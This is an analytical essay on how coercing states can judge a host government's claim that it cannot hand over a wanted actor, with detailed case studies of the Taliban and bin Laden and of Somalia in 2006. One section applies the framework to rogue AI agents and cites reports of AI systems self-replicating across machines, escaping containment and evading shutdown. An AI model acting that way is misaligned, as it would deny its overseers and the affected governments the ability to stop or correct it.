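# When a Host State Says It Cannot Surrender a Wanted Actor: Judging Inability, from Bin Laden to Rogue AI Agents

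## What it means for a state to say it cannot hand someone over

On 23 September 2001 a spokesman for the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, said Taliban officials could not find Osama bin Laden, the head of al-Qaeda and chief suspect in the attacks on New York and Washington twelve days earlier. PBS NewsHour's *Taliban Says Bin Laden is Missing* (2001) reports that on 20 September President George W. Bush had told the Taliban to turn him over or face military strikes. American officials had to decide whether the Taliban were unable or unwilling to hand him over, and what to do if they could not tell.

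The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, called the statement "laughable". The Independent reported that the director of a think tank in Islamabad was less sceptical. Cables in the National Security Archive's *The Taliban File Part III* (2005) show that American diplomats had pressed the Taliban more than thirty times to expel bin Laden, and by then few people in the US government were inclined to give the Taliban the benefit of the doubt.

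A case like this involves three parties. The host state is the government, recognised or not, of the territory where the wanted actor is located. The coercer is the state or group of states that demands surrender and threatens to penalise refusal. The harboured actor is the person, group or AI system that the coercer wants, whether or not the host protects it.

### Why a threat needs a host that can act

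A coercer tries to make the host seize the wanted man, so it depends on the host. *Coercion Theory (2020)*, an introduction for military practitioners, notes that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation. A threat of strikes is meant to make refusing worse for the host than handing him over. If the host cannot hand him over, the strikes will come whatever its leaders order, so the threat gives them no reason to try harder.

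In *Triadic Coercion*, Pearlman and Atzili examined seventy years of Israeli strikes and threats meant to make neighbouring states stop armed groups on their soil. They found that weaker hosts were harder to coerce, the opposite of what happens in an ordinary dispute. A host needs enough political cohesion to settle on a policy, the institutions to carry it out, and the standing at home to survive its unpopularity. Below some minimum of these, they argue, the coercer's military power makes no difference.

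Egypt is Pearlman and Atzili's clearest case. In the early 1950s Palestinian fighters crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. King Farouk's government and the officers who overthrew it both wanted the raids to end, but neither had the policing power in the Gaza Strip to stop them. After the Suez War of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser's much stronger regime ended the raids. But the war had also shown Nasser how a clash with Israel would go, which gave him more reason to act, so it is unclear how much of the change came from greater capacity and how much from stronger motive. The years before the war are better evidence of inability because, on Pearlman and Atzili's reading, the raids continued even though Egypt's rulers already wanted them to end.

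State capacity is what a government can get done on its territory through police, intelligence, courts, money and local loyalty. Coercers do not always ask whether a government has the capacity to do what they demand. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, an Israeli minister asked the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, whether the Lebanese government could stop the armed movement Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly answered that this "is not my business".

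### The steps of compliance

Handing over a wanted person requires a host state to do at least five things, and it can fail at any of them even if it wants to succeed. Suppose a bomb-maker has taken refuge in a hill district.

| Step | How a willing host can fail at it |
|---|---|
| Learn of the actor | He entered on a false passport, and no official knows that he is in the country. |
| Locate it | The police know that he is somewhere in the hills but have no informant there. |
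| Reach it | The police know the village, but a militia holds the only road in. |
| Seize or stop it | A police column gets to the house, and guards with heavier weapons drive it off. |
| Hold it or hand it over | He is in a cell until a jailer takes a bribe and leaves the door open. |

Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. If a government has an 80% chance of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones, it completes all five about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). So a fairly competent, honest government will often fail to hand someone over, and a single failure is weak evidence of bad faith.

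An outsider can test a host's claim that it cannot hand someone over only once the host names the step at which it is stuck. The Taliban's statement concerned only locating bin Laden, and Rumsfeld responded on that step, saying that the Taliban "know their country" and have networks all over it. The step also determines what help would be useful. Satellite photographs can help a government that does not know the village, but not one that knows it and cannot get past the militia.

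### Five conditions behind the same words

Strictly, a host is unable to hand someone over when it fails at one or more of these steps but would complete them if it could. It is pretending when it claims inability but could comply and chooses not to. Governments that say "we cannot" can be in at least five different conditions, some of which do not fit neatly into either category.

*Ignorance.* The host does not know that the actor is there, or does not know where. Information may be all that it lacks.

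In cases of *weak reach*, the host knows where the wanted actor is, but its police or army cannot get there or cannot win when they arrive. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues give the example of Joseph Kabila's government in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*. Hutu militias hostile to Rwanda operated from Congolese territory. Because the government controlled so little of that territory, they think Kabila was more likely unable to disarm the militias than backing them.

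*Compliance that would bring the government down.* The army could make the arrest tonight, and the government would not outlast the week.

A state may be divided, with some officials willing to comply while others block the order or warn the target. The foreign ministry may then be truthful about what its own people can do, even though another agency knows where the man is. Rumsfeld described the Taliban partly in these terms. RFE/RL reported that he spoke of one faction that was "pretending" not to know where al-Qaeda was, and of others who might break away from it.

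In a *refusal in disguise*, the host can comply but has decided not to. A week after the Taliban called bin Laden missing, VOA's *Taleban* (2001) reported their ambassador to Pakistan as saying that they had him under their control at a secret location. Perhaps they had found him in the meantime, but either way, the obstacle by 30 September was not that they could not find him. A host that refuses this way need not be a sponsor, meaning a government that wants the harboured actor to succeed and helps it. It may dislike its guest and still think surrender shameful, or not worth doing for another country's goodwill.

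Some people count a government as unable to hand someone over if doing so would bring it down, while others disagree. Pearlman and Atzili's account supports the first view, since it treats the standing to carry out an unpopular policy as part of a regime's strength, alongside its institutions. Putnam (1988), which describes diplomacy as a game that leaders play abroad and at home at once, draws a related distinction between voluntary defection, where a leader breaks an agreement because he prefers to, and involuntary defection, where he cannot get it through at home. One of its examples of involuntary defection is Japan's prime minister Sato, who made President Nixon a promise about textiles and could not deliver it.

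The other side replies that these officials have the means to comply but put their own survival first, and that threats are meant to change such priorities. If losing office counted as inability, hardly any government would be able to do anything its people hated. Outsiders also cannot tell how strong the opposition really is. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, formalized Putnam's idea and found that incomplete information about domestic actors is crucial to explaining why agreements fail at home. A leader who wants to refuse can exploit that uncertainty by exaggerating the danger.

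Much of this dispute can be resolved by asking when the government would fall. A host is unable, in the plain sense, to surrender someone if the order would set off a mutiny before the police reached the house. If it could complete the handover but would lose power afterwards, refusing is a choice, though possibly a forgivable one. This distinction matters less for predicting the effect of a threat, because a government that expects to fall whether it complies or refuses has little reason to prefer either.

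### Two ways to be wrong

A coercer that misjudges the reply can punish a host that cannot comply, or it can help one that will not.

Punishing a host that cannot comply destroys some of what it needs to comply. Bapat and colleagues review research finding that sanctions make a change of leadership more likely, and that abrupt changes combined with economic trouble often bring disorder, which helps the armed group. Punishment also harms the coercer. Pearlman and Atzili count 165 Israeli deaths in the 2006 war, against an average of four a year from Hezbollah's attacks in the previous six years. At that rate, the border clashes would have taken about forty years to kill as many. They concede that the rate might have risen or fallen without a war, and the comparison leaves out Lebanese deaths and any attacks the war deterred. Still, they found no sign that anyone in the Israeli leadership had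 made the calculation.

Helping a host that is unwilling to comply supports what the coercer wants to stop. The host may pass the money, equipment and intelligence on to the target or use them to warn it, and the target gains time. Bapat and colleagues recall two explanations for the Taliban's regrouping on Pakistan's side of the border in 2004. One was that President Pervez Musharraf was overstretched and needed more American support, and the other was that he was diverting part of that support to the militants. These explanations implied opposite policies. Sponsors also have a motive to look weak if coercers are known to punish sponsors and help states that are only weak.

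Punishing host states has not often worked. In the sanctions data that Bapat and colleagues used, covering 1945 to 2005, governments threatened sanctions against hosts of transnational terrorists in 25 cases and imposed them in 15. Four of the 15 had a positive outcome, and in all four the sender also threatened or used military force. The data do not show in how many of the other eleven cases the host was unable, rather than unwilling, to comply.

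How sure a coercer should be before it punishes depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let A be the harm from punishing a host that cannot comply, B the harm from helping one that can but will not, and p the probability that the host is pretending. If the right decision does no harm in either case, punishment is better only when pB is greater than (1 − p)A, or when the odds of pretence are higher than A divided by B. If wrongful punishment is three times as harmful as wasted help, the odds must exceed three to one, a probability of 75%.

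### How to weigh a sign

The remaining problem is to estimate p. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes a method that he and other CIA analysts tried. An analyst starts with the odds of one explanation over another. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely it would be under each explanation and divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In Zlotnick's example, if foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, their arrival doubles the odds of war. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

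Suppose the coercer offers to help with the search and the host refuses. Suppose also that 80% of pretenders would refuse such an offer, and that 40% of hosts that are truly unable would too, out of pride or because foreign soldiers would reduce their local support. These percentages are illustrative; nobody has measured them. If the coercer initially thought pretence and inability equally likely, it can picture 100 pretenders and 100 unable hosts. Eighty pretenders and 40 unable hosts refuse, so 80 of the 120 refusals come from pretenders, and the chance of pretence rises from one in two to two in three. If the coercer had initially put that chance at one in five, the same refusal would raise it to one in three. Both results are below the 75% in the previous example.

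The same test applies to the host's own statement. An honest government that cannot find a man and a lying one that can will both say they cannot find him. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the statement alone should barely change anyone's view of whether the host can find him. Rumsfeld's disbelief of the Taliban's claim rested on his opinion of their networks, so its weight depends on how good that opinion was.

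Several of the ways Zlotnick says the method can go wrong also apply here. The most important is treating different explanations as one. In his example, a large power that has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks moves troops to the border. By this stage, "no invasion" can only mean severe pressure short of invasion, which would also involve moving troops, so the analyst learns almost nothing from the movement. "Unable" also covers different situations. Refusing help may be fair evidence that a host is not merely ignorant, since an ignorant host would gain by accepting. But a government that would fall if foreign troops appeared in its villages might refuse as often as one that is pretending. If that is the only sort of inability still plausible, the chance of refusal is 80% either way, and the refusal is not evidence for either explanation.

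Signs can also overlap. A host that has turned down foreign soldiers would probably turn down foreign police too, so a coercer that doubles its odds again after the second refusal has counted one fact twice. Evidence also goes out of date, since a government that could not reach a valley in spring may have retaken it by autumn. And analysts tend to judge whether a report is true by whether it fits what they already believe. Zlotnick suggests that in 1962, analysts who doubted that the Soviet Union would do something as foolish as shipping missiles to Cuba would therefore doubt refugees who said they had seen them. A coercer already certain that the host is lying will likewise doubt evidence of an honest search.

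### The same reply about an AI system

Rogue AI agents are AI systems that act and keep themselves running without permission or control from anyone responsible for them. In the extreme form, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* calls rogue replication, agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown until no one can switch off the resulting population. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own containment, and that full escape was still hypothetical but perhaps near. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate (2026)* describes a test in which an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, copied itself across machines on three continents.

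Those machines are in some country's territory, so a government whose hospitals or power grid such agents are attacking may find that the copies run in another country and demand that the government there shut them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* notes that AI can do harm far from where people built it and that countries differ in their capacity to govern it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* sketches a possible future in which a rogue system copies itself to many rentable servers and the international community deletes every copy. That outcome requires every host to complete the steps of compliance, and some may reply that they cannot, citing any of the five conditions. The demand for bin Laden itself settled the first step, since the Taliban could hardly claim not to have heard of him. A government told that unidentified software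 is running somewhere among its rented servers may honestly be unable to complete that step.

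## Pin down the claim: the Taliban and bin Laden, 1997 to 2001

By September 2001 the Taliban had twice told American officials that they did not know where bin Laden was. At other times they had said that he was under their complete control, that they did not control him, and that Afghans would overthrow them if they gave him up. These statements could not all be true at once, but several men made them over four and a half years, and some may have been true when they were made. To check them, an outsider has to note who made each claim, when, and which step of compliance it concerned, and then work out what else would have to be true if the claim were true.

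### Six claims in two years

Most of the early claims are on record because American diplomats cabled reports of their meetings to Washington. *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias 2004) summarises cables that the National Security Archive, a research institute, obtained under freedom-of-information law. The April 1998 reply comes from *Staff Statement No. 5*, written by the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks. The July 1998 claim comes from an earlier National Security Archive release. Mullah Mohammed Omar was the Taliban's supreme leader.

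| Date | Speaker | Claim | Step it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1997 | Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, of the Taliban's inner council | The Taliban did not know where bin Laden was. | Locate |
| April 1998 | Taliban officials, to the American envoy Bill Richardson | They did not control him. | Seize or stop |
| July 1998 | An official, apparently Abdul Hakim Mujahid | They controlled him tightly, but Omar's commitment to him ruled out expulsion. | None: Omar would not order it |
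| September 1998 | Mujahid, envoy to the United Nations | 80% of Taliban officials opposed his presence, and he stayed because of Omar. | None: Omar again |
| October 1998 | Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil, a close aide to Omar | Afghans would overthrow the Taliban for handing him over. | Hand over |
| November 1998 | Syedur Rahman Haqqani, a junior official | Bin Laden was "totally under control". | None: he claims the earlier steps are complete |

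Only the first, second and fifth are claims of inability. Ehsan's may have been honest, because bin Laden had come from Sudan in May 1996 with the backing of a non-Taliban council in the eastern city of Jalalabad, which the Taliban did not take until that September. They later moved him to Kandahar, their southern stronghold, "to keep a better watch on him", as Muttawakil told the American ambassador to Pakistan. After that, they could not credibly say they did not know where he was without explaining how they had lost him.

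The April claim is less credible. That summer Prince Turki, the head of Saudi intelligence, used threats and possible bribes to get a commitment from the Taliban to hand bin Laden over. Omar may have been unable to keep that promise, but making it does not fit well with a belief that bin Laden was beyond his control. In August al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, and American missiles hit camps in Afghanistan. According to the 9/11 Commission, when Turki came back in September and asked whether the promise still stood, Omar said no, and the two sides shouted at each other. UPI (2004) reported testimony by Madeleine Albright, secretary of state at the time, that Turki called the Taliban "idiots and liars". She still thought the Taliban could be persuaded.

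Muttawakil's warning of an overthrow came a month after Mujahid told the Americans that very few Afghans wanted bin Laden there. Both statements could be true, because people can resent a guest and still be outraged if their rulers hand him to foreigners. Taliban officials attributed the danger to the Pashtun tribal code, which obliges a host to shelter anyone who asks for refuge. The missile strikes had probably increased the danger, because two Taliban religious leaders responded by ruling that Muslims must protect bin Laden. No one could check the warning without trying a handover.

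A more believable danger was that the Taliban might lose al-Qaeda's support if they expelled bin Laden. A State Department intelligence report of October 2001, in the National Security Archive's collection, describes the Taliban's growing reliance on al-Qaeda's money and military help against the Northern Alliance, their main opponents in the civil war. These officials had good reason not to mention this danger, because doing so would have meant admitting how much they owed bin Laden.

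If bin Laden was totally under the Taliban's control, he should not have been able to do what they had forbidden. They had promised to keep him away from the press, yet by the end of December 1998 he had given two interviews since the missile strikes and had used them to call for the killing of American, British and Israeli civilians. Haqqani explained that the Taliban had let him speak so that he could renounce terrorism, and that he had tricked them. By Haqqani's account, then, the Taliban decided who could see bin Laden, which requires much more control than knowing what town he lived in. He remained their guest despite the trick.

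How far the Taliban restrained bin Laden is still disputed. Common Dreams' *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror* (2010) makes the case that Omar kept him in strict isolation after 1998 to prevent plots against the United States, relying on declassified documents and an account by the Egyptian jihadist Abu'l Walid al-Masri. But the 9/11 Commission describes an intelligence report in which bin Laden boasted that Omar had given him a free hand in any country, provided he did not claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. Both sides had reason to exaggerate, bin Laden about his freedom and the Taliban about their control. Whatever restrictions the Taliban imposed did not stop him from planning the attacks of 2001.

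### February 1999: ten escorts and a missing man

On 3 February 1999 Karl Inderfurth, the American assistant secretary of state for South Asia, met Mullah Abdul Jalil, a close associate of Omar, in Islamabad. He warned Jalil that the United States would hold the Taliban responsible for anything bin Laden did. Inderfurth recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Face to Face With the Taliban* that Jalil called bin Laden a growing burden, but said that Afghan hospitality did not allow the Taliban to make him leave and that he was under their control in any case.

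Ten days later, on 13 February, Omar announced that bin Laden had disappeared. Rediff's *Osama bin Laden vanishes into thin air* (1999) gives the fullest account of what happened in between, much of it from Muttawakil. On 10 February the Taliban took away bin Laden's satellite telephone, forbade him to meet anyone and assigned him ten escorts. The interior ministry sent some to protect him, the secret service sent others to "spy on him", and the foreign ministry sent men because he was a foreign guest. Omar later wrote that he had no information about bin Laden, dead or alive, and that bin Laden had been free to stay in Afghanistan or leave it. The escorts had not returned by the end of the month.

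Ten employees of three government departments left with bin Laden, so Omar's denial implied that none of those departments had heard from them since, which an outsider could check. A foreign government could have asked for the men's names, the time of their last message and their orders. Muttawakil had already disclosed the orders, which were to go where bin Laden wanted to go, as far as they could. He also doubted that they had left the country. Since the men had been told to accompany bin Laden, he had not escaped from them. If they were still with him and could send word, the Taliban could find out where he was. If they could not send word, that would be odd for men sent to spy on him.

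Other details in Rediff's account suggest that bin Laden had not gone far. His four wives and his children stayed in Kandahar, in a compound he had built for his Arab followers. This is weak evidence, since a man fleeing in a hurry may leave his family behind, but the people he was most likely to contact were still within the Taliban's reach. Many people in Kandahar thought he was nearby. Some named Islam Dara, a warren of caves and stone barracks about 90 kilometres away that Afghan fighters had used against the Soviet army. Villagers there had seen scores of Arabs arrive, starting about two weeks before he disappeared. One night they saw twenty minivans and off-road vehicles with blackened windows. A miller in a nearby village said that everyone knew they were bin Laden's people.

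If the villagers had their dates right, the move began in late January, before the Taliban assigned the escorts and before Jalil told Inderfurth that bin Laden was under control. The villagers saw only bin Laden's followers, so their account does not prove that he was there. But a government that wanted to find him could have started by questioning the miller. Land mines protected the base and only footpaths led to it, so the Taliban might have known where he was but been unable to get in. But Omar's claim was about locating bin Laden, not reaching him.

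American officials disagreed about what had happened. On 17 February a State Department spokesman said that the United States had no information on where bin Laden was and none that he had left Afghanistan, according to the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999). RFE/RL (1999) reported that US officials believed the Taliban knew where he was hiding. Senior officials quoted in CBS News' *Bin Laden Still In Afghanistan* (1999) thought that he was still in the country but no longer directly under Taliban control. If the Taliban knew where he was, Omar's statement was a lie, but if they no longer directly controlled him, they may really have failed to hold him. CBS also reported that he was thought to travel with as many as 200 militiamen sworn to protect him. Ten escorts could hardly have arrested a man with that many guards, though they could have reported on him.

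Later evidence favours the first view. On 22 May 1999 Jalaluddin Haqqani, a Taliban minister and military commander with close links to Arab militants, told an American diplomat that the Taliban had placed tight controls on bin Laden and that leaving him where he was might be the best solution. According to the embassy's cable, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Usama bin Ladin* (1999), the Taliban had been giving this answer for months. That leaves little time for them to have lost him and found him again. In August the Voice of America reporter Anger (1999) described bin Laden in *U-S* as living in Afghanistan under Taliban protection.

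### September 2001, day by day

On 20 September, the day of Bush's ultimatum, a council of Afghan clerics decided that bin Laden should leave the country voluntarily, at a time of his own choosing. PBS NewsHour reported that officials set out to give him the edict on 22 September. On 23 September, the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, said that officials had been searching for him for two days but that "he has not been traced".

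The Taliban were looking for bin Laden to invite him to leave. Wagner (2001), in *Bin Laden is missing, says Taliban*, quotes a news agency's account in which Omar's spokesman said that bin Laden, once found, would be told the clerics' decision and could then choose whether to stay. So, by the Taliban's own account, even a successful search would not have led to a handover.

Few in Washington believed them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said outright that she did not, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, suggested that the Taliban were looking for a way out of a "terrible box". Wagner's report contained a better reason for doubt than these opinions about motive. Taliban leaders had said in the past that they could get messages to bin Laden by radio, through Taliban security men who travelled with him. If that was still true, they did not need to send messengers to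 look for him. He might have ordered radio silence after the attacks for fear that the Americans were listening, but then the Taliban could have said that they had lost contact with their own men, and when.

Over the following week Zaeef's answers kept changing. According to HeraldNet's *Taliban* (2001), he said that the Taliban could not find bin Laden, then implied that bin Laden might have left Afghanistan, then said that they could reach him by messenger but did not know exactly where he was. On Sunday 30 September Zaeef said that the Taliban had bin Laden under control and that only the people responsible for his security knew where he was. In CNN's *Taliban Officials Say They Know Location of bin Laden* (2001), Zaeef told a reporter that bin Laden had received the clerics' declaration but had not responded. He also said that the Taliban would not hand bin Laden over to anyone, but that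 evidence of guilt might change things. Western diplomats in Islamabad thought Zaeef was buying time.

Rumsfeld did not accept this either. According to RFE/RL (2001), he said the Taliban had claimed only days before that they did not know where bin Laden was, so he had no reason to believe anything they said. But that earlier denial gave the Taliban an excuse for not surrendering bin Laden, and they gave up the excuse when they admitted knowing where he was. They did so a week after a threat of war, when a government that had really lost him would have had much less reason to make such an admission. The Taliban did have one motive to bluff, since they wanted negotiations and needed something to offer. Even so, their admission deserves more weight than their denial because it hurt their own case.

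### Was "lost" a signal?

Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's covert operations in Afghanistan in the 1980s, thought the Americans had misread the Taliban. "We don't do signals," he said of his own side in The Washington Post's *Taliban Met With U.S. Often* (2001). He argued that the Taliban wanted to be rid of bin Laden but could not be seen giving a fellow Muslim to a Western power. In his view, when they said bin Laden was lost, they meant that he was no longer under their protection and that the Americans could come and take him. On this interpretation, the claim of inability was a request for help, and the Taliban had set bin Laden up for capture more than once.

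A fair amount of evidence supports this claim. In an October 1998 cable summarised by Elias, a Pakistani official said that the Taliban wanted to get rid of bin Laden and recommended that Washington buy him for a large sum. In another, from February 2001, a Taliban representative told the Americans that his side "wished your missiles had hit him". The 9/11 Commission found that Pakistani officials thought in December 1998 that the Taliban would not object if others went in to get him. Three months before the attacks, Fard and Ridgeway (2001) reported in *The Accidental Operative* that the Taliban had offered to turn him over in a deal brokered by Laili Helms, the niece of a former CIA director, and that the United States had refused.

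In February 1999, when the Taliban said bin Laden was lost, they also sent men to protect him, which fits poorly with the reading that they were announcing an end to their protection. RFE/RL reported that Omar also said handing him over would have been a "black blemish" on Afghan history. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a leader secretly inviting a raid would have to say something similar in public. A private conversation in May 1999 is better evidence, because in it Jalaluddin Haqqani asked the Americans not to send any more missiles.

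In the autumn of 2001 the Americans in effect offered what Bearden said the Taliban had been asking for. Common Dreams' *US Refusal 2001 Taliban Offer Gave bin Laden Free Pass* (2011) recounts talks between Robert Grenier, the CIA's station chief in Islamabad, and Mullah Osmani, a senior Taliban commander. Grenier said the Taliban could surrender bin Laden, deal with him themselves, or let the Americans find him on their own. The last two options required no public surrender to a Western power, but Osmani rejected all three. He later rejected a proposal that he overthrow Omar and announce the handover himself. Osmani was under threat of invasion and may have had no authority to accept, but his refusal is hard to explain if the leadership had been hoping for such an offer since 1999.

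The Americans and their critics disagree about how much room for compromise the United States had left the Taliban before then. The Washington Post reported that the State Department never softened its demand for a trial in the American justice system. But Inderfurth and Michael Sheehan, the department's counterterrorism chief, said in CNN's *Former State Department Officials Talk About Contacts With Taliban* (2001) that the Taliban could have held any proceedings they liked in Afghanistan first, so long as bin Laden then faced justice. CNN's report named Kenya, Tanzania and Saudi Arabia as acceptable places for that. In October 1999, the month the United Nations voted sanctions against them, the Taliban proposed having a panel of Islamic scholars try him or letting outsiders monitor him in Afghanistan, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin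 Laden Over 30 Times* (2004). Monitoring could work only if the Taliban knew where he was and could keep him there.

Bearden was probably right about some of the Taliban. Mullah Mohammed Khaksar, who was deputy interior minister under the Taliban, told the Associated Press in 2002 that he had gone to Peshawar in April 1999 to ask American diplomats for help in removing Omar, because Omar supported bin Laden (*Ex-Taliban chief tried to remove leader*, Indiana Daily Student, 2002). By 2002 the Taliban had fallen, and Khaksar had reason to present himself as a dissident. But one of the diplomats confirmed the meeting, and Khaksar showed the agency a letter in which that diplomat explained Washington's reluctance to back Afghan factions. By Muttawakil's account, some of the escorts of February 1999 worked for Khaksar's ministry, so a man like him was as well placed as anyone to send the signal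 that Bearden describes. Yet when Khaksar did approach the Americans, he told them plainly what he wanted, and the diplomat turned him down in the letter.

### Which contradictions were telling

In a divided state, two contradictory statements may both be honest reports from different parts of the government. Mujahid's 80% figure and Muttawakil's fear of an overthrow are easy to read this way, and Mujahid's complaint that Omar alone kept bin Laden in the country is itself a report of division. Zaeef's changes of story in September 2001 may also have been honest. An ambassador in Islamabad repeats what his capital tells him, and on 30 September he said that only the security people knew where bin Laden was. His answers are poor evidence about his honesty but better evidence about the state he served, because if its security men were guarding bin Laden, the state had located him, whatever its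 foreign ministry knew.

Omar's claim in February 1999 that he had no information about bin Laden is harder to excuse. Jalil, who said on the 3rd that bin Laden was under control, was close to Omar, and Muttawakil, who described the ten escorts, spoke for Omar. Their circle had just surrounded bin Laden with its own agents. A rival faction might have hidden bin Laden's whereabouts from Omar, but Muttawakil did not suggest this, and Omar did not complain that anyone had deceived him.

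The timing of the two disappearances is only limited evidence that the Taliban invented them to escape pressure. Both came within days of an American warning, but bin Laden could also have gone into hiding because he feared an attack. In 1999 many people in Kandahar expected more missiles and thought he had left for that reason. The escorts and the radio are stronger evidence, since a government that had really lost him would be much less likely to have its own men with him.

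The Taliban leadership was divided. American intelligence picked up arguments inside the Taliban over whether bin Laden could stay, and in November 1999 officials in Washington thought the Taliban were looking for a face-saving way out. At the end of that year the council of ministers voted unanimously to stand by him. The 9/11 Commission records that Omar executed at least one subordinate who opposed his policy, so the vote is weak evidence of what the ministers thought and better evidence that Omar made the decision. When the supreme leader himself is blocking a handover, division below him does not make the government unable to comply, because he could order it. The division might have given outsiders someone to work with, but Khaksar asked for help removing Omar, which the United States was not willing to give in the spring of 1999.

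## Find out who could carry out the demand: Somalia, 2006 to 2011

Mullah Omar could have ordered bin Laden's arrest, even if his own followers had then turned on him. When the United States demanded three al-Qaeda men from Somalia in the summer of 2006, it was unclear whether any Somali leader could give such an order and expect obedience. Until an outsider knows that, a host's honesty matters little. If the person answering the demand commands nobody who could make the arrest, the wanted men will stay free whether or not the answer is truthful.

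The most important of the three was Fazul Abdullah Mohammed, a Comorian who led al-Qaeda's operations in East Africa. American prosecutors had indicted him over the 1998 embassy bombings in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, which killed 224 people. The others were Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhan and Abu Talha al-Sudani. American officials sometimes called all three the embassy bombers, but *Al-Qaida Operatives in East Africa*, a State Department list, connects Nabhan with the 2002 attacks on a hotel and an Israeli airliner in Mombasa, Kenya.

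### Who held what in 2006

Somalia had had no effective central government since 1991. In mid-2006 a coercer could have taken its demand to any of three groups.

| Group | What it held | Why it might comply | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional Federal Government | The town of Baidoa, and foreign recognition | It needed foreign money and protection | It had no forces where the men were likely to be |
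| Militia leaders | Much of Mogadishu, until June | They had American backing | The Islamic Courts had just beaten them |
| Islamic Courts | Mogadishu and a growing part of the south | They wanted to avoid a foreign attack | Some of their own leaders were apparently sheltering the men |

Negotiators had formed the transitional government in Kenya in 2004. It was so weak that American officials counted its arrival in Somalia in January 2006 as major progress. Jendayi Frazer, the assistant secretary of state for African affairs, wrote in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Somalia* (2007) that its institutions lacked "any administrative and institutional capacity".

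For a time, the militia leaders were more useful to Washington. The Washington Times (2006) described them as secular warlords who had been fighting one another since 1991 and had the Bush administration's backing. They called themselves the Alliance for the Restoration of Peace and Counter-Terrorism, and the CIA reportedly supported them. In public, Frazer acknowledged only that the United States was trying to build relationships with people who could help locate terrorists. By June the Courts had driven the alliance out of the capital, so the Somalis most willing to hunt the three men could no longer do so.

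The Courts had begun as neighbourhood tribunals, which clans and businessmen set up to bring some order to Mogadishu. They controlled the city after what *More than Counter-Terrorism* (Prendergast, 2006) called a decisive victory over the faction leaders. Frazer still described the institutions in Baidoa as the only legitimate framework for governing Somalia, but she asked the Courts to turn the men over. This was inconsistent but sensible, because the government in Baidoa, whatever its legal standing, could not leave its own town and had no means of carrying out the demand.

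### What the Courts could order

On 17 June Sheikh Sharif Sheikh Ahmed, the Courts' chairman, denied that anyone in his group was involved with international terrorists. Three days later a Courts commander, Yusuf Indohaadde, said there were no foreign terrorists in Somalia and asked his accusers to tell him exactly where they were. The Long War Journal's *al Qaeda in Somalia* (2006) reported that within days of the chairman's denial a senior member of the Courts appeared in a video fighting Somali clans alongside Arab fighters.

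The video disproved Indohaadde's general claim about foreigners, but it did not show that anyone in the Courts knew where Fazul was. Indohaadde's request for locations is harder to interpret, because a commander acting in good faith would want them, and so would one who meant to warn the men.

At a hearing printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Somalia* (2006), a congressman quoted Henry Crumpton, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, as saying that the Courts were "clearly lying" when they said they did not know where al-Qaeda was. Asked whether she agreed, Frazer answered that the Courts were a heterogeneous group and that militant hard-liners among them were sheltering terrorists. Crumpton had treated the Courts as a single actor. If Frazer was right, Sheikh Sharif might not have known where Fazul was, or might have known but been unable to seize him,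 while another leader of the same movement hid him.

Neither official had much information, at least from diplomatic sources. The United States had no embassy in Somalia, and Senator Russell Feingold said Crumpton had told him that only one full-time official, based in Kenya, worked on the country. On 11 July Frazer told senators she was not certain how much control the Courts had even in Mogadishu. The Sudan Tribune's *US cites African support for policy on Somalia* (2006) reported that she doubted the Courts could overcome clan barriers.

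There was some public evidence of the Courts' authority. Michael Hess of the US aid agency testified at the same hearing that, according to aid groups, the Courts had removed most roadblocks. Gunmen at Somali roadblocks live off the tolls, so the Courts could evidently make them give up an income. But many of those gunmen had probably belonged to the losing side, whereas arresting Fazul would have meant sending one part of the Courts against another. The Courts also had less authority beyond the capital. On 3 July, in the southern region of Lower Juba, one militia attacked a food convoy because another had won the contract to guard it, and three fighters died.

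On 22 June, in Khartoum, the Courts' delegates and the transitional government agreed to stop fighting and stop expanding. Outsiders could see that the Courts kept taking territory until December. Either the leaders who made the agreement did not mean it, or they could not restrain the militias, and both explanations made it less likely that they would hand over Fazul.

Crumpton was probably right that some people in the Courts knew where the men were. But there was no evidence that the people who spoke for the Courts could have handed them over, and threatening Sheikh Sharif was useless if he could not surrender the men. The Courts were closest to a divided state, and outsiders also could not tell which part was stronger.

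### A willing government in the capital

Ethiopia regarded the Courts as a threat to its border and had warned them not to attack Baidoa. In June Frazer said Washington had urged the Ethiopians to stay out. In December Ethiopia invaded, drove the Courts from Mogadishu and opened the way for the transitional government to move in. On 31 December the transitional government's prime minister, Ali Mohamed Gedi, said the embassy suspects were sheltering in the Islamists' stronghold. OODA Loop (2006) summarised his remarks to the Associated Press, in which he promised to hand the suspects to the United States if his side captured them alive.

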